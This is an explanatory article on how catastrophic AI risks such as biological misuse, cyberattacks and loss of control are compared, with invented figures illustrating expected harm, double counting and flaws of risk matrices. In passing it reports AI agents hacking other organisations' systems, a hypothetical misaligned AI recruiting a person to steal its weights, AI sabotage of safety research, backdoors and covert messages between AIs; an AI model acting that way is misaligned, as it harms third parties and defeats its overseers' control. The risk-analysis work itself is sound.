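# Comparing Catastrophic Risks of Different Kinds: How Misuse, Loss of Control and Other Pathways Are Weighed Together

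## What is being compared, and who has to compare it

Comparing catastrophic risks means assessing different kinds of danger together so that one person or organisation can decide what to do about all of them. Governments do this with floods, epidemics and terrorist attacks. Artificial intelligence adds dangers that resemble each other even less. One is misuse, in which a person intentionally uses an AI system to cause harm. For example, a terrorist might use one to help make a biological weapon. Another is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and become impossible to correct or stop. Each is a pathway, a causal route from a source of danger to a catastrophe.

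Suppose an AI developer has $10 million to spend on safety next year. The money could pay for filters that block requests for help with weapons, or for research and monitoring meant to catch models that behave in unintended ways. Because money spent on one can't go to the other, whoever signs the budget has compared the two risks, even if nobody wrote the comparison down. Even an equal split rests on some view of what each half will buy.

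### Who has to decide

Developers face the risks of misuse and loss of control at the same time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned investors in its filing for a stock market listing that people could use its models to help develop chemical and biological weapons. According to NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*, the filing also warned that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, could do damage "before effective intervention is possible". A developer trains the model, builds the safeguards, chooses when to release and holds usage data that outsiders lack. It also earns the revenue, which gives it a reason to find the risk acceptable. Some developers now publish their ratings of several pathways together, as Anthropic did for four pathways in its *Risk Report* (2026).

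A regulator, by contrast, mainly has to decide how much risk anyone may impose and hold every firm to the same standard. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration, rather than individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. In AI, companies wrote safety frameworks before regulators set rules, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that these frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. A regulator who builds on a company's framework may also inherit the company's judgement about which risk pathways to include. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets developers express risk estimates as scores, matrices or probability distributions, so two estimates can both comply with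 the code and still be hard to compare.

National risk offices can do little about the sources of most dangers, and much of their work is preparing for the consequences. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is for emergency planners, businesses and voluntary organisations. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), also from the UK Government, explains that officials assess the register's 95 risks on the same scales of likelihood and impact. The risks range from surface water flooding to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and the impact score covers seven dimensions, including human welfare, the economy and the environment.

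AI does not fit this scheme well. The government classes AI's evolving impact as a chronic risk, meaning one that erodes security or prosperity over many years. It assesses this impact by a separate method in the *Chronic risks analysis*, which covers 26 such risks. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a ministerial answer to a parliamentary question, Jarvis (2026) said that loss-of-control scenarios belong in the separate AI risk register of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. A planner can compare a biological attack with a flood on a single grid, but has to consult another department's register to include loss of control.

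A philanthropic funder can't order anyone to do anything, but it has the widest choice, since it can leave AI and pay for asteroid surveys or vaccine research instead. In *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* (2018), Seth Baum and Anthony Barrett, founders of the think tank Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, argue that a comparison on that scale must establish what the risks are, how big they are, what actions can reduce them, and by how much. For a funder, most of the work is in answering the last two questions.

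### An invented portfolio, and the terms it illustrates

A portfolio is all the pathways that one decision-maker has to manage with one budget and one set of decisions. The example portfolio below has three pathways. Its figures are invented to show the arithmetic and are not estimates.

| Pathway (all figures invented) | Probability per year (range) | Severity | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
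| Biological misuse | 0.2% (0.1–0.4%) | 1 million deaths | 2,000 |
| Cyberattack | 5% (3–8%) | 1,000 deaths and $20 billion | 50 |
| Loss of control | 0.1% (0.005–2%) | 8 billion deaths | 8 million |

Probability is the chance that an event happens within a stated period. Biological misuse in the table has a 1 in 500 chance of happening each year, and nearly twice that over two years. UK officials judge malicious risks over two years and other risks over five, so their percentages for the two kinds of risk are not directly comparable. Severity is the size of the harm if the event happens, which for biological misuse in the table is a million deaths.

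Expected harm combines the two. It is the probability of each possible harm times its size, summed over all the possible harms:

$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_i p_i \times h_i$$

Each pathway in the table has a single outcome, so its expected harm is the yearly probability of that outcome multiplied by its size. For biological misuse, 0.002 × 1,000,000 gives 2,000 deaths a year. For the cyberattack, 0.05 × 1,000 gives 50 deaths, and multiplying the damage by the same probability gives $1 billion. For loss of control, 0.001 × 8,000,000,000 gives 8 million deaths. No actual year would resemble these averages. Biological misuse, for example, kills a million people in one year out of 500, on average, and nobody in the other 499. Analysts disagree about whether pathways should be compared by such averages.

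Residual risk is what remains once safeguards are in place. If filters stop nine of every ten dangerous requests, the residual risk comes from the one that gets through. The probabilities in the table are for residual risk, assuming that present safeguards are running.

A risk limit is the level of risk above which a decision-maker will not proceed. Ziosi and colleagues report that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

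Total risk, the combined risk from all pathways, has two meanings that people often confuse. It can mean the probability that at least one catastrophe happens, which in the example portfolio is between 5% and 5.3% a year and comes almost entirely from the cyberattack. It can also mean summed expected harm, which is 8,002,050 deaths a year, more than 99.9% of them from loss of control. The pathway that contributes most to total risk therefore depends on which meaning is used.

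Across the ranges in the table, biological misuse produces between 1,000 and 4,000 expected deaths a year, and loss of control produces between 400,000 and 160 million. Even the lowest figure for loss of control is a hundred times the highest for biological misuse, so loss of control ranks higher by expected deaths in every combination in the table. The ranking could change if the true probability of loss of control were far below the bottom of its range. At one in 4 million a year, loss of control would produce only as many expected deaths as the central estimate for biological misuse. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and create false precision, especially when used to compare risks across domains or allocate resources, the two uses at issue here.

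### Why the comparison is hard

The cyberattack in the table causes financial losses as well as deaths, and comparing its $20 billion loss with deaths requires someone to choose an exchange rate between money and lives. Real AI risks involve more kinds of harm. Ziosi and colleagues list economic harms, physical harms, diffuse social harms such as the erosion of trust, and violations of rights such as discrimination, and concede that these "may seem incommensurable" when added together. Even deaths can't be compared by number alone. Baum and Barrett distinguish catastrophes from which civilisation recovers, catastrophes that leave survivors in a permanently diminished state, and extinction, which also prevents every later generation from existing. On their account, 8 billion deaths can be far more than 8,000 times as bad as a million deaths, or less than 8,000 times as bad if the smaller disaster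 does lasting damage to the world's long-term course.

The risks also differ in who bears the harm. A cyberattack may fall mostly on the customers of one bank or the patients of one hospital group. A biological weapon can kill people in countries that had no say in building or regulating the AI system involved. Loss of control at the severity in the table harms everyone, including the people who profited from taking the risk. Counting deaths alone misses these differences. Officials working on national risk registers have faced a milder version of this problem. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* describes a review group set up to examine disproportionate effects on vulnerable people.

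The evidence is also far better for some pathways than for others. Baum and Barrett illustrate the extremes with asteroids and artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much more intelligent than people. Asteroid impacts follow Newtonian mechanics, the Earth carries a record of past collisions, and astronomers can survey the rocks now in orbit. But nobody knows well how a large impact would affect human society. Superintelligence did not exist when Baum and Barrett wrote, and experts disagreed about whether or when anyone would build it. They analyzed its risk with a fault tree, a diagram of the conditions that must all hold for the catastrophe to occur, such as a failure of containment. The diagram makes the assumptions explicit, but its input numbers remain highly uncertain.

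Misuse and loss of control fall between these extremes, at different points. Attempts at misuse can leave traces in a developer's logs. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked, among other things, research that could have led to biological weapons, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026). The logs show only the attempts that someone caught, not the total number of attempts or the chance that one succeeds. For loss of control, Ziosi and colleagues find no relevant historical data. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes it as "hypothesized" in its summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. That description now needs some qualification because, as NDTV reports, Anthropic's filing disclosed that four of its models had hacked into other organisations' systems. Such incidents are evidence that models can act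 outside the limits their developers set, but they don't establish how often a permanent, catastrophic loss of control would occur.

### Three questions that a comparison can answer

People who ask for a comparison may want to know which risk is largest, where additional effort would do the most good, or whether the total risk is acceptable. These are separate questions, and they can have different answers for the example portfolio.

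Asking which risk is largest calls for a ranking, such as a national risk register provides. In the example portfolio, loss of control ranks first by expected deaths, but the cyberattack does by probability.

The value of the next unit of effort depends on what the effort changes. "Large risks do not necessarily offer better risk reduction opportunities," as Baum and Barrett put it. They measure the cost-effectiveness of an action by the fall in probability it brings about, divided by its cost:

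$$\text{cost-effectiveness of } a = \frac{P_{\text{without } a} - P_{\text{with } a}}{C(a)}$$

The formula leaves out severity because it treats every global catastrophe as equally severe, an acknowledged simplification. The pathways in the example portfolio differ so much in severity that it has to be included. If $10 million could either halve the probability of the cyberattack or cut that of biological misuse by 1%, spending it on the cyberattack would prevent 25 expected deaths a year, and spending it on biological misuse would prevent 20. Reducing the cyberattack risk would be the better use of the money, even though biological misuse causes forty times as many expected deaths.

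Loss of control complicates this because its expected harm is so large that almost any reduction in it would outweigh the benefits of other work. A programme that halved biological misuse would prevent 1,000 expected deaths a year. Research on loss of control would prevent as many by reducing the risk of loss of control by one part in 8,000. An advocate of the research can fairly call that a low bar. A sceptic can reply that nobody could detect so small a change when estimates of the probability vary by a factor of 400, and that the research might achieve nothing or make the risk worse. They then disagree about whether the research reduces the risk at all, and a better estimate of the size of the risk would not settle that.

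Baum and Barrett compare choosing projects on a limited budget to the knapsack problem in operations research, the problem of packing the most valuable set of items into a limited space. One large project may crowd out several small ones that would together do more. They also point out that ranking matters less for measures that reduce the harm from many catastrophes at once, such as spare capacity in supply chains. A funder can support these without first deciding which catastrophe is worst. This doesn't apply to extinction, because resilience only helps if there are survivors.

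To judge whether the risks as a whole are acceptable, a decision-maker has to compare them with a limit, not just with each other. The UK nuclear industry, in the figures that Ziosi and colleagues cite, treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. That limit was not made for AI and is used here only as an illustration. In the example portfolio, loss of control has a one in 1,000 chance of killing everyone in a given year, so each person's risk of dying from it is ten times the nuclear limit. Suppose the developer finds a programme that halves this risk for $10 million. The programme would reduce expected deaths by 4 million a year, which is better value than anything else in the portfolio, but the remaining risk would still be five times the limit. The programme is worth funding, yet a regulator applying that limit would still refuse permission to proceed.

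Developers mostly do not make this last judgement in their published frameworks. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies tend to decide whether each risk is acceptable separately, and that criteria for the combined risk are often absent or implicit. They add that it remains unclear whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

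## Defining the pathways so that nothing is counted twice or left out

A developer has to decide where one pathway ends and the next begins before it can judge its risks, whether separately or together. That choice affects how the pathways rank. In the example portfolio, the cyberattack ranks first by probability, at 5% a year. If an analyst split it evenly into 30 kinds of target, such as power grids, hospitals and banks, each would have a probability of about 0.17%. Biological misuse, at 0.2%, would then rank first, even though the total risk of a cyberattack would be unchanged. Splitting can also bring a pathway under a limit. A firm that refuses any pathway above 1% a year would reject the cyberattack as one entry but accept it as six entries of about 0.83% each.

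Merging pathways also loses information. If the firm put biological misuse and the cyberattack under a single heading, the combined pathway would have 2,050 expected deaths and a probability of roughly 5.2% a year (the figure is approximate because the two may depend on each other). A reader of the merged entry couldn't tell that nearly all of the probability comes from the cyberattack and nearly all of the expected deaths come from biological misuse.

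### Dividing by source, by domain or by dimension

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, divides risks by their source, starting with which actor, if any, has bad intent. In misuse, that actor is a user who instructs the AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, it is the AI system, which knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. Mistakes are harms that the system causes without realising it. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it didn't know that the line needed maintenance. Structural risks come from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm.

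This division is meant to group risks that call for similar safeguards. Shah and colleagues then set aside two of the four areas. They expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to keep severe mistakes rare, and they think structural risks often need new norms or institutions that a developer can't supply. Both choices are reasonable in a plan for technical research, but a funder who used the remaining two areas as a full list of pathways would have no entry for an unintended war among countries racing to build AI.

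Shah and colleagues also state that their areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". One of their examples involves both misuse and misalignment: a misaligned AI system recruits a malicious person to help it steal its own weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The overlap matters little in a research plan, because a developer can apply safeguards from both areas, but a sum of expected deaths could count the scenario twice.

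The EU's code of practice divides risks mostly by domain. Its safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, names four "specified systemic risks" that every developer who signs the code must assess. Three are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, which means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The fourth, loss of control, describes how a harm comes about without specifying the harm. If people lost the ability to shut down a model and it then attacked a power grid, a developer could file the event under loss of control or cyberattacks.

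Developers who sign must also search for risks beyond these four. The prompts for that search include major accidents, environmental harm and concentration of power. Being on the list affects how developers judge a risk, as well as whether they look for it. For the four specified risks, they must define risk tiers by what the model can do. For any other risk, they may use different criteria if tiers don't suit.

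A third approach describes each risk by its features and does not try to sort risks into boxes. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses seven dimensions:

| Dimension | What it records |
|---|---|
| Intent | Whether someone means to cause the harm |
| Competency | Whether the AI system causes harm by succeeding at something or by failing |
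| Entity | Whether humans, AI systems or both bring it about |
| Polarity | Whether one agent causes it or several do by interacting |
| Linearity | Whether it follows a direct chain of causes or involves feedback loops and cascades |
| Reach | Whether the harm stays mostly with those involved or spills over to third parties |
| Order | Whether it is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier effect |

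Chin scores six risks in this way. Weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks match on every dimension except entity, because AI systems could in theory carry out a cyberattack without human involvement. Loss of control appears as two risks, a sudden takeover by a single superintelligent system and a gradual displacement of human labour by AI across the economy until people lose their autonomy. These differ on four of the seven dimensions, so by this measure a portfolio with one entry for loss of control combines two risks that have less in common than weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks do.

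The scores are open to dispute. Chin rates the reach of chemical and biological weapons as internalised, meaning that the harm falls mostly on people involved in the activity, although an engineered pandemic would kill mostly bystanders. For gradual loss of control, the summary table and the main text differ on competency and order. Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective. The scheme also can't produce a ranking, because it assigns no probabilities or severities. It works better for checking an existing list. It can show that one entry covers two very different routes, or that every entry is a direct effect and indirect effects are missing.

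### Whether misuse and misalignment belong apart

Most lists of AI risks separate harm that people intend from harm that AI systems cause by themselves. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo (2024) argued for dropping that distinction because AI is shifting from tools to agents. In his view, misusing an agent will mostly mean telling it to pursue a goal autonomously, and events will then unfold much as they would if the agent had chosen the goal itself. The two cases differ only at the start, which may not be the part that matters most.

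Ngo pairs technical problems in misalignment with similar ones in misuse. Developers use much of the same infrastructure to monitor AI systems for signs of misalignment and users for signs of misuse. They worry that a model may behave well at first and badly later, and that an outsider may have planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour. In both cases they need to find the inputs that set off the change. Secret messages between AI systems pose a similar problem to jailbreaks, the prompts people write to get past a model's safeguards, because both are inputs that lead a model to do something bad.

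Ngo argues that, for governance, the size of the actor matters more than whether the actor is human. Militaries have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, though people usually discuss these weapons as a danger from terrorists. Worry about terrorists counts in favour of keeping powerful models closed. But states will have powerful AI whether or not developers publish their models, so someone worried about states might want open models to help with defence. Likewise, a misaligned AI on a single server in the Bahamas is a different threat from one deployed throughout a major military.

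Ngo proposes the term "misaligned coalition" for any group of humans and AIs trying to seize power illegitimately. The term would cover terrorist groups and law-breaking corporations, usually without anyone needing to know whether the humans or the AIs were in charge. He admits that he has no clear way to classify such coalitions other than by size, from small to large.

The case for keeping the distinction is that many of the safeguards differ. Shah and colleagues want developers to prevent misuse by keeping dangerous capabilities away from bad actors, which means training models to refuse harmful requests, limiting access to vetted users and protecting the weights from theft. They want to address misalignment with better oversight during training and then controls that treat the model as an untrusted insider. Vetting users doesn't stop a model from pursuing harmful aims of its own. However,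 their plan uses monitoring and access controls against both risks, which supports Ngo's point about shared work.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. If they are right, a technique could lower the risk from misalignment and raise the risk from misuse by a similar amount, and a single entry for misaligned coalitions would show no change.

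For a portfolio, that is a strong reason to keep misuse and loss of control apart. Ngo's point about the size of the actor still stands, but a list can record actor size within each pathway. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) already makes this distinction for chemical and biological weapons. One threshold concerns help for people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, and another concerns well-resourced teams that could use a model in place of scarce experts to develop novel weapons. A filter might stop the first group but only delay the second.

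### Anthropic's short list and the missing cyber entry

No developer can study every pathway in depth. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 report that concentrating on a few risks would produce better safeguards than spreading its staff across many, and it published its criteria for choosing those risks. It looks for threats that are both highly likely and potentially very damaging, sometimes by roughly estimating expected harm and sometimes by informal judgement. AI must also clearly add to the risk that other technologies already create. Anthropic gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern. It also considers whether work on one threat would help with others, and whether warning signs would be hard to get.

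Some of these criteria measure the size of a risk, but the last ones concern the value of working on it. The list is therefore not a ranking of the largest dangers. A danger can be missing because it is small, because AI adds little to it, or because Anthropic would learn little about anything else by working on it.

Cyberattacks are the most disputed omission. Anthropic's July 2026 policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and one for automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Its August risk report has three threat models because it treats the weapons as one, according to the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, and it also omits cyberattacks.

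In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls this exclusion "odd, even now". He understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks Anthropic has to deal with them in practice. Both positions have some appeal because the cyberattack in the example portfolio ranks last by expected deaths but first by probability.

Anthropic's conduct supports Mowshowitz's position. He notes that the company raised its misalignment rating in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog rud.is, describes how Anthropic held a model back from general release and launched Project Glasswing, an effort to secure critical software. Anthropic also considers cyber offence when it assesses distillation attacks, in which someone trains another model on Claude's outputs. It counts the copy's improvement on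 tests of coding, cyber offence or biology as one sign of success. A danger that can affect ratings and the timing of a release should have its own entry.

Mowshowitz also worries more broadly that once a company has chosen its example threats, it will treat them as the only ones that matter. Anthropic's handling of honest mistakes supports this worry and shows that a company can stop covering a kind of harm just by changing a definition. In February, its category for sabotage by AI models included "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations", but the August version, he reports, leaves honest mistakes out. As an example of harm that could be missed, he points to July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In his view, much of the harm, including damage to OpenAI's own training process, was incidental to what the agents were trying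 to do.

### Risk factors and double counting

A cyberattack can kill people directly, for instance by shutting down hospitals. It can also be a risk factor, which does harm by making other catastrophes more likely, as when thieves steal a model and strip out its safeguards.

Several entries on developers' lists are at least partly risk factors. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI concerns sabotage that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". A model might, for example, tamper with the safety research its developer relies on. Automated AI research worries Anthropic partly because it could make the other threats develop very quickly. Chin's second-order risks are similar. Automation might cause mass unemployment, which might then cause political breakdown.

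Anthropic's February report offers a way to size such a factor. Suppose sabotage raises the likelihood of a global catastrophe by 50% in proportional terms. A probability of 0.1% would become 0.15%. If the catastrophe has probability $p$ and causes harm $H$, the extra expected harm is

$$1.5\,pH - pH = 0.5\,pH$$

which is half the expected harm of the catastrophe itself. Anthropic had in mind rises of 50% or more, and on that basis it described the potential impact of sabotage as nearly as big as that of the catastrophes it would make more likely.

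This calculation assumes that the sabotage happens. To get the expected harm that sabotage adds to a portfolio, an analyst must also multiply by the chance of sabotage. With $q$ for that chance and $r$ for the proportional rise, the added harm is

$$q \times r \times pH$$

In the example portfolio, loss of control has an expected harm of 8 million deaths a year. If this figure leaves out sabotage, and we invent a 20% chance of sabotage that would raise the probability of loss of control by half, sabotage adds 0.2 × 0.5 × 8 million, or 800,000 expected deaths a year.

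Double counting begins when two teams fill in the list. One team estimates sabotage and reports 800,000. The other estimates loss of control with everything taken into account, including the possibility of sabotage, and reports 8.8 million. Each figure is correct, but their sum is not:

| How the list is filled in (all figures invented) | Loss of control | Sabotage | Sum of expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
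| Loss of control without sabotage, sabotage as a separate entry | 8 million | 800,000 | 8.8 million |
| Loss of control with sabotage included, no separate entry | 8.8 million | – | 8.8 million |
| Loss of control with sabotage included, and a separate entry | 8.8 million | 800,000 | 9.6 million |

The last row counts 800,000 deaths twice. In this example, sabotage causes deaths only through loss of control, so those deaths are already included in the 8.8 million. Verbal ratings can hide the same error. A board that sees "low" beside both sabotage and loss of control may think they are two separate dangers.

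Estimates for several risk factors can't simply be added together, even when the analyst avoids this mistake. Suppose two factors are both present, each raises the probability of loss of control by 50%, and their effects multiply. Either one alone would add 4 million expected deaths a year to the original 8 million. Together they multiply the risk by 2.25, which adds 10 million, or 2 million more than the sum of their separate effects. Those 2 million deaths depend on both factors, so they can't be attributed to just one.

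A risk factor can also add more expected deaths than the catastrophe it works through would cause without it. If sabotage were certain to happen and tripled the probability of loss of control, it would add 16 million expected deaths a year, twice the original figure. That number helps someone decide whether to pay for protection against sabotage, because it shows how much the total would fall if the sabotage stopped. It should be listed in a separate column, outside the sum, because the figures for different factors can overlap. In the case of the two factors, removing either one would save 6 million expected deaths, but removing both would save only 10 million.

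### A test for a usable list

Before using a list, its compilers can test it on scenarios near the borders between pathways. If two people put the same scenario under different pathways, the entries overlap. A simple rule for the example portfolio is to classify each scenario by who set out to cause the harm. A biological weapon that a terrorist builds with an AI system's help belongs under biological misuse. One that an AI system builds on its own, after people have lost the ability to stop it, belongs under loss of control. The misaligned system that recruits a malicious accomplice also belongs under loss of control, because the system began the plan. This rule decides only where to count the deaths, so the developer can still use safeguards against misuse to stop the accomplice.

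Each entry also needs to include the period, the safeguards assumed to be running, the smallest harm that counts, and whether the estimate covers one developer's systems or everyone's. If a risk factor is involved, the entry should include a note on whether the probability already accounts for it. In the sabotage example, that note would have prevented an error of 800,000 deaths in the estimate.

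The list should end with an entry stating what it leaves out and why. The example portfolio has several gaps. Suppose an AI agent attacks a hospital network without anyone asking it to, patients die, and engineers shut the agent down the next day. If the cyberattack entry covers only attacks that people intend, these deaths don't belong there. They don't count as loss of control either, because people were able to stop the system. Structural risks and harmful manipulation have no entry. If nobody can estimate these dangers, the compilers should leave their probabilities blank rather than enter zero, which would imply that they can't happen. They should also label the sum as the total for the listed pathways only.

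## Putting unlike harms on a common scale

Even a well-made list of pathways can measure harm in different units. The example portfolio, for instance, gives the cyberattack's harm as both deaths and $20 billion. Ranking pathways by severity requires putting all their harms on one scale.

### Deaths and money

Deaths are the simplest unit, because people broadly agree on what counts as one. But counting only deaths assigns zero to any harm that doesn't kill. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) covers eight categories of AI risk, including discrimination and socioeconomic disruption, which could do great damage with few deaths or none.

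More kinds of harm can be compared if they are converted to money. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's guidance *Safety Risk Matrices*, one chart can cover several kinds of loss if they can all be expressed in common terms, such as monetary impact. This requires putting a price on a death. Suppose, for illustration, that a decision-maker uses $10 million. The cyberattack's $20 billion then equals 2,000 deaths, which raises its severity to 3,000 and its expected harm from 50 to 150 deaths a year. It still ranks below biological misuse, at 2,000 deaths a year. The two would tie only if the price of a death fell to about $513,000, so people who disagree about the exact price can often agree on the order.

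Pricing deaths in dollars doesn't work when the harm is everyone's death. At $10 million each, 8 billion deaths come to $80 quadrillion, hundreds of times the world's annual economic output. Governments base such prices on what people will pay to reduce a small risk of death, and nobody has ever faced a choice that could be used to price the death of everyone.

Dollar estimates can also look more exact than they are. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate of $500 billion for the yearly cost of cybercrime without AI, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. People reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. The $500 billion estimate includes spending on defence but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations.

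Their formula for the expected harm from one route of attack, $j$, is

$$E[H_j] = N_j \times P_j \times h_j$$

where $N_j$ is the number of attempts a year, $P_j$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds and $h_j$ is the average harm of a success. Each domain has its own unit of harm. An auditor can therefore use the formula to compare two companies' limits on cyber risk, but not to compare cyber risk with biological risk. For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues don't estimate harm at all, because it could worsen many dangers and has no single route to harm. They ask whether a model breaks the existing trend in the rate of AI progress.

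### Severity bands

The UK's National Risk Register sorts likelihood and impact into five bands each. These are the bands in the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025):

| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
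| 5 | Above 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The 2026 edition of the UK's National Risk Register has the same likelihood bands. Its middle impact band also appears to be the same. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives the limits of that band as 200 deaths and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds.

Both scales are logarithmic. A risk that scores 3 for likelihood is about five times as likely as one that scores 2, and the upper limit for deaths also rises fivefold with each step. This lets officials put an outbreak of a plant pest and a pandemic on the same chart. Adding the two scores roughly corresponds to multiplying probability by deaths, so a risk with scores of 2 and 4 has about the same expected deaths as one with scores of 4 and 2.

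However, the top impact band has no upper limit. The UK Government explains that in 2026 officials raised the impact score for a failure of the water supply to 5, the same score they give a pandemic in which up to half the population falls ill. A million deaths and 8 billion deaths would also both score 5. If the scale continued upwards, with each band starting at five times as many deaths as the one before, they would score 9 and 14.

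The example portfolio shows how much this matters. Over two years, the period officials use for malicious risks, the pathways would score as follows:

| Pathway (all figures invented) | Likelihood over two years | Likelihood score | Impact score | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 9.75% | 4 | 5 | 50 |
| Biological misuse | 0.4% | 2 | 5 | 2,000 |
| Loss of control | Just under 0.2% | 1 | 5 | 8 million |

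The cyberattack scores 5 for impact because of its cost, since 1,000 deaths alone would score 4. All three pathways are in the top impact band, so only likelihood separates them, and it ranks them in exactly the reverse order of their expected deaths. Over five years, the period used for non-malicious risks, loss of control would score 2 for likelihood and share a cell with biological misuse, even though loss of control has 4,000 times as many expected deaths.

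An emergency planner may not mind a chart that puts a pandemic and loss of control on one scale, because hospitals run out of beds in either disaster and no local plan covers extinction. But the same chart would badly mislead a funder choosing between vaccine research and work on loss of control.

The bands leave out other things too. Officials score a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version of an event that remains after they discard the highly unlikely ones. Extreme versions of an event may not affect the score, because it describes one scenario and not the average over all possible scenarios. Officials also focus on harm within the UK, even when the event happens abroad.

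### Weighted scores on several criteria

A register that covers several kinds of harm needs a rule for combining them. Under the 2015 method in the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies*, officials scored five dimensions (deaths, illness or injury, social disruption, economic harm and psychological impact) from 0 to 5 and took the mean. An event that scored 5 for deaths and 0 for everything else would get an overall score of 1 and rank below an event that scored 2 on every dimension.

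Officials now score seven dimensions of impact, and the most severe consequences largely determine the overall score. If the worst dimension alone decided it, an event with mass deaths would score 5, and so would an event that killed as many people and also wrecked the economy.

Analysts often use a weighted average instead:

$$S = \sum_k w_k s_k$$

Here $s_k$ is the score on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. Weights make value judgements visible, but when the scores are logarithmic, the same weights can imply unexpectedly different trade-offs at different points on the scale. Suppose officials gave equal weight to the register's bands for deaths and cost. Going from 4 deaths to 20 would add one point, and so would going from a cost of £3 billion to £30 billion. An extra 16 deaths would then count the same in the average as an extra £27 billion, or about £1.7 billion per death. But going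 from 500 deaths to 2,500 also adds one point, as does going from £3 million to £30 million, which implies a price of £13,500 per death. Nobody would choose both prices on purpose, and an analyst can avoid the problem by converting the harms to one unit before sorting them into bands.

### When a matrix puts the smaller risk on top

A chart of likelihood against impact is called a risk matrix. The reversal in the example portfolio came from an open-ended top band, but ordinary bands can cause one too, and the US risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that this is a general weakness. Here are two invented risks, scored with the register's bands:

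| Risk (invented) | Likelihood | Deaths | Scores (likelihood, impact) | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5% | 190 | 3, 3 | 8.55 |
| B | 6% | 45 | 4, 3 | 2.7 |

Risk B ranks higher on the matrix, since it has the same impact score as A and a higher likelihood score. Yet A has more than three times the expected deaths, because it is near the top of both its bands while B is near the bottom of both its bands. A reversal like this can't happen when one risk is in a higher band on both axes, since its probability and harm must then both be larger. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats a case from Cox in which the matrix in a US military standard reverses the order of two fuel-leak hazards.

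Cox found that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Most other pairs get identical ratings or ratings that don't show which hazard poses the greater risk.

Risk matrices perform worst when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that more likely risks tend to be less severe. Cox calls a matrix potentially "worse than useless" in this case. Suppose probability and harm are each measured from 0 to 1, and a matrix rates a risk "medium" if one of the two is above 0.5 and "low" if neither is. Suppose also that the two figures add up to 0.75 for every risk. A risk with 0.375 for each is "low" and has an expected harm of 0.14, while a risk with a probability of 0.65 and a harm of 0.1 is "medium" and has an expected harm of 0.065. Every "low" risk in this set has more expected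 harm than every "medium" one, so tossing a coin would rank them better than the matrix does.

The project management blog Eight to Late (2009) points out that such correlations are common because many situations combine frequent small risks with rare large ones. The example portfolio also combines the two.

Cox also argues that nobody can assign a severity category objectively when the consequences are uncertain, so two users may give the same risk opposite ratings. In *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (2009), Cox shows that funding projects from the top of a ranked list may not produce the best combination when the projects' uncertain benefits are correlated. For example, two highly ranked safeguards might both fail if the same assumption is wrong, so a lower-ranked safeguard that doesn't rely on that assumption could be a better second purchase.

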